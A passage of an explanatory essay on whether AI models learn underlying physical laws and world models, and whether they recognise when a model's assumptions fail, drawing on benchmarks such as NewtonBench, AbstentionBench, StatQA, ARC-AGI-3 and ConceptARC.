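respecting the board = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

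Both scores are necessary, because a network that always answered 1 would be perfect on the first and fail the second completely. The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 means perfect performance and 0 means performance no better than that of an uninformative model.

For orbits, the board is replaced by Newton's state, which consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses. The labels are numbers calculated from this state. The researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly. The network did badly. Its copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

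### Five wrong laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tested the network on force itself. They fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in a set of 10,000 solar systems. To see what law these predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits some numbers. It should have found

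F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

It found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of the predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance.

The oracle shows that the task was possible. It predicted each force from the two most similar states in the training data, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. The oracle had an advantage because it received the masses, while the network had to infer them. But the researchers made that inference easier by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data.

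The paper concludes that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, according to its appendix, the five samples were random draws from the same test set, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when no simple formula fits. The five formulas therefore show that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that the network contains five laws.

A smaller experiment tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The models were told that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law of gravitation appears often in the text that such models learn from, so they probably had trouble connecting it to unlabelled numbers. The experiment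 covered only five solar systems.

### Enough of the board to play

In the Othello experiments, networks with five different designs learned from 20 million games, and the moves they rated most likely were nearly always legal. Yet after fine-tuning, the transformer scored only 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer that had the same fine-tuning but had not first learned from the games scored 0.71 and 0.84 on these measures.

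The networks seem instead to have learned which moves are legal. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to reproduce the board, they often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. In the probe, they also gave more similar answers for two different boards when both allowed the same moves. This is a kind of coarse-graining, in which the network merges boards that are equivalent for its training task. The merged description is enough to choose a legal move but not to count the pieces.

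The networks do seem to have learned something else about the board. After fine-tuning on another task, the transformer that had learned to play identified which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer that hadn't learned to play.

The probe's main limitation is that a researcher has to propose the law to test. A low score shows that the network doesn't generalize according to that law, but not what it does instead. For orbits, an obvious alternative to Newton's forces is Kepler's ellipse.

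### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for both and traced part of the earlier failure to the 7,000 bins. A network represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random. Neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike at first than distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. In the network that Vafa's group had released, the best linear estimate of a bin's true coordinate from these numbers had an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

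In small tests with a wave in one dimension, Liu's group found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

When the researchers replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The errors grew because a network that forecasts many steps ahead has to use its own predictions as input. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, because the network had to learn to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the best settings for each method, coordinates then gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of training data tested.

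The last change was to how many past positions the network received. In Newtonian mechanics, two are enough for a short time step Δt:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration a(t) bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to this acceleration. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

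Liu and colleagues used linear probes to see which quantities the trained networks contained. A linear probe finds the weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that best matches a chosen quantity. The table gives the approximate R² of the best match.

| Past positions the network receives | Force on the planet | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

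An R² of 0.9 means a typical error of about 32% of the quantity's usual spread, which is about ten times the 3% error for an R² of 0.999.

The ellipse network made better long-range forecasts because its method is less sensitive to noise, so the ellipse is the better abstraction for predicting where an undisturbed planet will be in a few years. It would be worse for a spacecraft that has just fired its engine, because most of the 100 positions would describe an orbit the spacecraft had left, while the force method needs only two positions from after the burn. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would generally perform better in unfamiliar situations.

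Two positions were enough partly because every sun in their simulation had the same pull. In the earlier simulation, the stars had different masses. Two positions don't reveal a star's mass, so a network would need at least three. The researchers also chose two because they knew Newton's equation requires it. This is a much smaller hint than the law of gravity itself, but someone studying an unknown system wouldn't have it.

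### What a linear probe can show

A quantity can be easy to read out of a network, with a high R², even if the network doesn't use it to make predictions. Vafa and colleagues point out that several descriptions may be readable from the same network, in which case a probe can't show which one the network relies on. Even the ellipse network contained a rough version of the force.

A stronger test, as in causal abstraction, would be to change the numbers that seem to stand for force and see whether the predicted path bends by the right amount. Linear probes are also limited to finding what researchers look for, and researchers know to look for force and mass because Newton had already introduced them.

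The inductive bias probe avoids the first problem by testing what a network does, but a poor result could also come from the fine-tuning. The two experiments are therefore compatible. A network might contain an accurate value for the force and still not apply it to a new task after fine-tuning on a hundred examples.

### Building in more structure

Some systems recover physical laws more reliably because researchers give them more information at the start. In symbolic regression, the user chooses the variables and mathematical operations, and the program searches for a formula. One common method, genetic programming, imitates evolution. Given the lengths L and periods T of some pendulums, the program might start with random formulas such as T = L + 3 and T = sin L. It keeps those that fit best, changes or recombines parts of them, and repeats. Many versions also penalize long formulas, so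 that T = 2.006√L scores better than a much longer formula that fits the noise slightly better.

Since the 1990s, researchers have used genetic programming to search for formulas that fit data, a task called symbolic regression. Some recent systems have language models propose the formulas. But a formula that fits the data isn't necessarily the underlying law. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, note that symbolic regression often produces complicated formulas that barely resemble the mechanism behind the data.

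In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023), Pablo Lemos and colleagues combined symbolic regression with a neural network designed for interacting bodies. According to Vafa and colleagues, Lemos's team built Newton's laws of motion into the network, and it recovered his law of gravitation from data on orbits. Newton also used his laws of motion to infer the force from the orbits, so the system repeated that step of his work, but it didn't have to come up with the idea that forces cause accelerations.

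### Asking language models to find a law

Language models can run experiments and write down a formula, so researchers can check the law itself, but a model may have memorized that law. For *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) therefore altered 12 familiar laws to produce 108 new ones. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Each law appears in three settings (alone, in a simple system and in a complex system), which makes 324 tasks. The model chooses values such as masses and distances, receives the results and submits a formula. The formula counts as correct if it has the right form, even if its constants are off.

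GPT-5 did best of 11 models from 2025, with 75.9% correct overall and 40.3% for the hardest laws in complex systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 65.4% overall and 16.7% on the hardest tasks, where the other nine all scored below 6%. Small measurement errors made GPT-5-mini much less likely to find the right formula, and it did so less and less often as Zheng and colleagues increased the noise, although its formulas predicted almost as well as before. The astronomers of 1680 similarly had several rules that fit their data about equally well.

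Letting the models write and run code helped weak ones and hurt some strong ones. GPT-4.1 improved from 5.8% to 18.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. The researchers suspect that stronger models used the code to refine a formula that was good enough and stopped trying other kinds of formula, but their evidence is only correlational.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer, lightweight model, failed on NewtonBench. The most common failure was making a claim that the model's own experiments didn't support. In about a quarter of the failures, the model identified evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. The researchers then had models keep an explicit record of each hypothesis and the evidence for and against it, which raised accuracy on NewtonBench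 by up to 19.9% relative to the best alternative method.

The 22 simulated worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* follow stranger laws. For example, forces may change over time or come from invisible particles. The model releases test particles, observes their paths, and submits both a program that predicts motion and an explanation in words. To pass, the model needs a program with an error below 10% and an explanation that scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

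Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and half within five attempts. GPT-5.5 predicted motion more accurately but passed fewer worlds, 21.7% on a single attempt and 36.4% within five. Its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, but its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers. Both models struggled most in worlds with important latent variables, such as hidden particles or extra dimensions. Another Claude model graded the explanations, but simple favouritism is unlikely because it rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher when the models had fewer rounds.

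The newest models still show this gap between predicting well and finding the law. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 118 problems from current research. In one setting, the task is to improve on published formulas using real data. In the other, it is to experiment on a simulator whose hidden law is a published formula with new terms added. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100.

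| Model | Fit to new data | Consistency with known science | Recovery of the hidden law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

A fit score of 50 means that a formula predicts as well as the best published one. In the last column, a model gets 50 for the published formula alone and 100 for the complete hidden law, so Claude Opus 5.5's average is only slightly better than reproducing the published formulas. Memory can help with reproducing them, since Claude Opus 5.5 could write down 44% of them given just a description of the variables. GPT-6's 72.5 is clearly better, because a model can't score that high without finding many of the new terms.

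Huang and colleagues found that when one model's formula fit the data better than another's, it was also more consistent with known science only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Weaker models proposed formulas as good as the leading models' but often submitted worse ones. *EurekaBench* (2026) reports that the strongest agents are close to human scientists in predictive accuracy but well below them in scientific insight.

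### Finding a law without being asked

In all these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not tell models this in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, where the models could push and throw things or build tools such as a pendulum. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one law of physics was different, but the prompt was only an invitation to explore.

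GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. Most of Astra's other reports were well supported but incomplete. In one, it established that some red balls attract each other but not how the attraction depends on distance. Claude Opus 5 also identified the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the two models with the highest evidence scores all come from OpenAI, so the difference in evidence scores may partly reflect what this judge accepts.

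Astra's success rate rose to 28.6% when the researchers told it that the laws might be different and gave it a clue. Allowing it 500 turns instead of 100 didn't help, because it usually stopped after about 40.

In one scene, a red ball started moving by itself while Astra was holding a blue one. Astra postponed its planned test to investigate and found that any push or throw briefly switched off a force on the red ball. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed something similar but carried on with its original plan.

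The models also reported laws that didn't exist. In the one scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of the reports for claiming an altered law or giving an unsupported explanation. For instance, a ball rolled farther on a grey tile after equal pushes, and a DeepSeek model concluded that the tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could have explained the result.

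## Can AI systems tell which model applies and when its assumptions fail?

A person who knows the small-angle formula for a pendulum must still notice when a swing is too wide for it. AI systems also need to recognize when a model doesn't apply, whether they learned it from text or worked it out by experiment. Researchers have tested parts of this skill in language models with statistics questions, unanswerable questions, altered puzzles and unfamiliar games. Many of the failures they found were in language models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed.

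### Choosing a statistical test

Suppose 10 patients take a drug and 10 take a placebo. Four people in the drug group get a headache, and nobody in the placebo group does. If the drug has no effect, the chance of such an uneven split is 2.5% according to the chi-squared test, a common method. But the test relies on an approximation that usually needs at least five expected cases per group, and here an even split would give each group only two headaches. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use the approximation, gives 8.7%. A researcher who counts anything below 5% as evidence would blame the drug after a chi-squared test but not after Fisher's.

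*Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models avoid this kind of mistake. Its benchmark, StatQA, has 11,623 questions about tables of data. The model is told each column's name and data type, whether its values are normally distributed, and the number of rows. It must pick the relevant columns and every method whose conditions the data meet. An answer with any omission or wrong choice is marked wrong.

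| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without help | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o, with an example and notes on when each method applies | 64.8% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, without help | 23.6% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, after training on similar questions | 77.1% |
| Statistics postgraduates, from memory | 23.3% |
| Statistics postgraduates, with reference notes | 53.5% |

The notes helped GPT-4o most with tests like the one for headaches, raising its score from 19.5% to 65.2%. But when the GPT and LLaMA-3 models made mistakes, they had usually picked the right kind of test and overlooked its conditions, sometimes even when given the notes, while people more often picked the wrong kind of test.

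The human figures come from only three postgraduates answering 117 questions, and the models are from 2024. The best result came from a small model that had been trained on similar questions, so the low scores probably reflected a lack of such training more than a fixed limit. StatQA also leaves out part of an analyst's job, because the model is told whether the data are normally distributed. A working analyst has to check this and find out things the table may not show, such as whether several rows come from the same patient.

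### Questions with a missing premise

A dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give the dog if the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, so a good reply asks for it. This example comes from *AbstentionBench*, a set of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions that Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others are mathematics and science problems from which the researchers deleted everything before the final question.

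"AbstentionBench" tested whether 20 language models would abstain from answering by admitting that they didn't know, asking for a missing fact or pointing out a false premise. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the versions without it. Another language model graded the replies, and its grades matched those of human judges 88% of the time.

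Training may explain the drop. Developers often reward a reasoning model when its final answer matches a known solution. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Kirichenko and colleagues studied a family of models whose developers had released each stage of training, and found that the stage with this kind of reward reduced abstention.

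*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models often identified early on that a premise was missing but were slow to settle on that judgement. They went back over the question, guessed at what the user meant, and wrote two to four times as much as they did for well-defined questions. Models without reasoning training quickly identified the gap and gave short replies. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain when it wasn't.

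So at least part of the failure was in how the models handled their uncertainty. That should be easier to fix than failing to notice the problem. A carefully written instruction did make models abstain more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that instructions alone are enough. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results show what to test for in newer models but not how often those models fail.

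### Familiar problems that have changed

In Luchins's water-measuring experiments, people who had practised a long rule kept trying it on puzzles where it no longer worked. Language models have seen far more standard problems than any person, so we might expect them to make the same mistake.

Letter puzzles are an early example. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? One study found that GPT-3 solved such puzzles about as well as people. But *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in later studies of GPT-3 and GPT-4, variations that made no difference to people lowered the models' scores. The human comparison matters because an altered puzzle may be harder for everyone.

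Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, shows a hint of the same weakness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common rules before making its first move, but it scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Since the older model did better, that game can't have been too hard for every model of this kind. Ning thinks the pattern fits a model that had trained on similar games. But this is one private benchmark, and the result on a single game could be a fluke.

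A model has a much easier task when it is told that a problem may be altered. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, found the altered law of physics in the simulated room more often after the researchers warned it that the laws might be different and gave it a clue.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released a set of games called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of coloured squares, and the player acts by pressing keys or clicking. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels add new rules or combine old ones. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games.

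The score depends on how many actions the model takes. For each level, it is

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human reference gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. At launch the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players. A low score can therefore mean that the model solved the game slowly.

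The best score at launch was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

All these scores come from the standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. Between moves, it keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the like-for-like figure is 62.7%.

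Memory clearly matters a great deal on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when its reasoning was retained. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be nearly fivefold, but OpenAI's own title is *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so those two figures may not come from the same games. Either way, some of the earlier low scores came from models losing track of rules they had already worked out.

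With the second harness, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This would be hard to achieve by trying moves at random. But developers may have trained recent models on similar games, because the format has been public since March. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), warns that training data increasingly targeted earlier ARC puzzles. ARC Prize also notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world.

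*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) examined how players find the rules. The researchers asked 64 people to think aloud while playing 25 of the games, and compared 144 successful attempts with the records of language models. Both groups borrowed models from familiar games. One person took an object for a teleport pipe like those in *Mario*, and gave up the idea when it didn't work. One language model compared a game to peg solitaire. People more often described rules loosely, for example by saying that an enemy follows the player but leaving out the delay. Half of the human attempts included a loose description, compared with 14% of the successful attempts by language models with special harnesses.

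The language models in successful attempts corrected 451 of their 593 wrong beliefs about the rules, or 76%. People corrected 11 of the 15 that the researchers could identify from their speech. These figures probably overstate how well either group recovers in general, because a player who never drops a wrong belief is less likely to finish. The models apparently never corrected the other 142 wrong beliefs but still won those games. Winning shows that a player's understanding of the rules was good enough for that game, but some of it may still be wrong.

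### Right answers from the wrong rule

Researchers can test for this more directly by asking for a puzzle's rule as well as its answer. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, then makes the same change to a new grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 was far behind people on these puzzles. By 2025 the best models had caught up with people, so Beger and colleagues asked three of these models to write down the rule they had found.

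In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but it relies on numbers that were used only to turn the picture into text. Beger and colleagues classified such rules as unintended, and rules that didn't fit the examples as wrong.

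| | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

An unintended rule can work for some grids and fail for others. In a puzzle where the answer is the middle colour in a row, Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often and return the one with the second-smallest number. For a row of colours numbered 2, 5, 8, this gives 5, which is right. For 8, 2, 5, it still gives 5, but the middle colour is 2.

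The comparison with people isn't quite even. People saw coloured pictures, so they had no numbers to exploit, and about 19% of the rules behind their correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If people used a shortcut in all of those cases, their shortcut rate would be close to o3's, though that seems unlikely. Grid accuracy can also understate how well a model finds the intended rules. When o3 saw pictures instead of numbers, it got 29.2% of the grids right but found the intended rule for 40.0%.

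*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the openly available models from 2026, a year Beger and colleagues didn't cover, on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The models often solved some grids in a puzzle and missed others. If a model had always either applied the right rule to all ten grids or missed all ten, its two percentages would be equal.

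Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how the models represent puzzles internally. The models represented puzzles similarly when they involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even if their rules were quite different. They often represented puzzles about the same spatial concept, such as "inside and outside", differently. So the models had formed abstractions, but mostly not the ones the designers used to group the puzzles. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the results may not apply to a system like Astra.

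### Can people check an AI's choice of model?

A person who relies on an AI system's model could ask the system to state the model's assumptions. In Beger and colleagues' study, the answer grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, so the stated rules were a reasonable guide to the answers. But a match doesn't prove that the system used the stated rule, because another rule might produce the same grid.

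The checker can test a stated rule by changing something the rule treats as irrelevant. If the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, swapping the numbers for red and blue shouldn't affect which objects the model removes. If it does, the stated rule is incomplete. Even if the same objects are removed, the model may still be relying on something else, such as size. Beger and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggest that models had overfitted to the usual colour numbers on two other sets of ARC puzzles, which a list of stated assumptions would be unlikely to mention.

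A final answer can also leave out doubts that appeared in the reasoning, as in the tests with missing premises, so it helps to read the reasoning where it is available. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games alongside the models' reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It can't do this fully for Astra's best scores, because the harness that produced them hides part of the reasoning even from the testers.

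An explicit model that people can run is easier to test than a description in words. In another ARC-AGI-3 setup, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added the rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. A person could test such a program without understanding it, by choosing a position and checking whether the game does what the program predicts.

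However, running a program doesn't reveal where it will fail. To foresee that a program for a pendulum's period will fail on the Moon, someone has to find the figure for the Earth's gravity in the code and know what it means. This can be difficult. One of Astra's notes begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which ARC Prize explains as a level, a rotation and the start of a list of lengths. Experts at ARC Prize could decode it, but most people couldn't, and a model of an economy or a disease would be far more complicated.

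The checker also needs predictions that could expose an error. Suppose the correct rule removes the top and bottom objects, and each grid has three objects of different sizes in random positions. The top and bottom objects are the two smallest in one grid out of three, so a wrong rule that removes the two smallest would fit three examples with probability 1/27. It would fit ten more about once in 59,000 times. But if the puzzle maker always put the largest object in the middle, the wrong rule would pass every test. To expose the error, the checker has to think of the other rule and choose a grid on which the two disagree.

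Repeating a question independently would often reveal that an AI model doesn't have one settled rule. Beger and colleagues ran three models three times each on 48 puzzles. Each model's overall accuracy was stable, but its rule for a puzzle fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

Agreement between replications is less informative if they share a weakness. On the puzzle about the middle colour, Gemini gave a rule very similar to Claude's and also got the right answer. The two models come from different companies, but both received the colours as numbers, so they shared a weakness, as the predator models did. A replication that used pictures, or new data that someone else collected, would be a better check.

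All of these checks depend on the person knowing enough to judge the result. In StatQA, statistics postgraduates working from memory chose the columns and methods correctly less than a quarter of the time, so they would have struggled to check an AI's choice without reference notes. But people and language models tended to make different mistakes, which suggests they might catch more errors together. Zhu and colleagues recommend studying such teams but did not test one.

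### How well do AI systems check themselves?

The best systems can arguably do much of this checking already. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote programs that express them precisely, and compared its predictions with the results without being told to. Earlier language models with good harnesses corrected about three quarters of their mistaken beliefs in the games they won. Within six months of the March 2026 scores, language models had shown that they could learn the rules of a new game, though those scores might have suggested otherwise. The failures with missing premises are even older, so developers have had more than a year to work on them.

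The case against relying on AI systems to judge which model applies is that some other tasks lack the quick feedback of a game. Astra could compare each prediction with the next screen, and the rules stayed the same long enough for it to correct its mistakes. A question with a missing premise provides no such feedback, and neither does a statistical test whose conditions fail, since it still produces a number that looks normal. In the simulated room, systems could run experiments but weren't told that a law was different, and even Astra usually stopped before it had established the altered law.

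The second case seems stronger for decisions where mistakes would take a long time to show. ARC-AGI-3 scores are good evidence that a system can revise a model after a prediction fails, but weak evidence that it will question a model before then. A more direct test would be to give a current system the headache data, ask for a chi-squared test, and see whether it objects to the small numbers before it reports the 2.5%.
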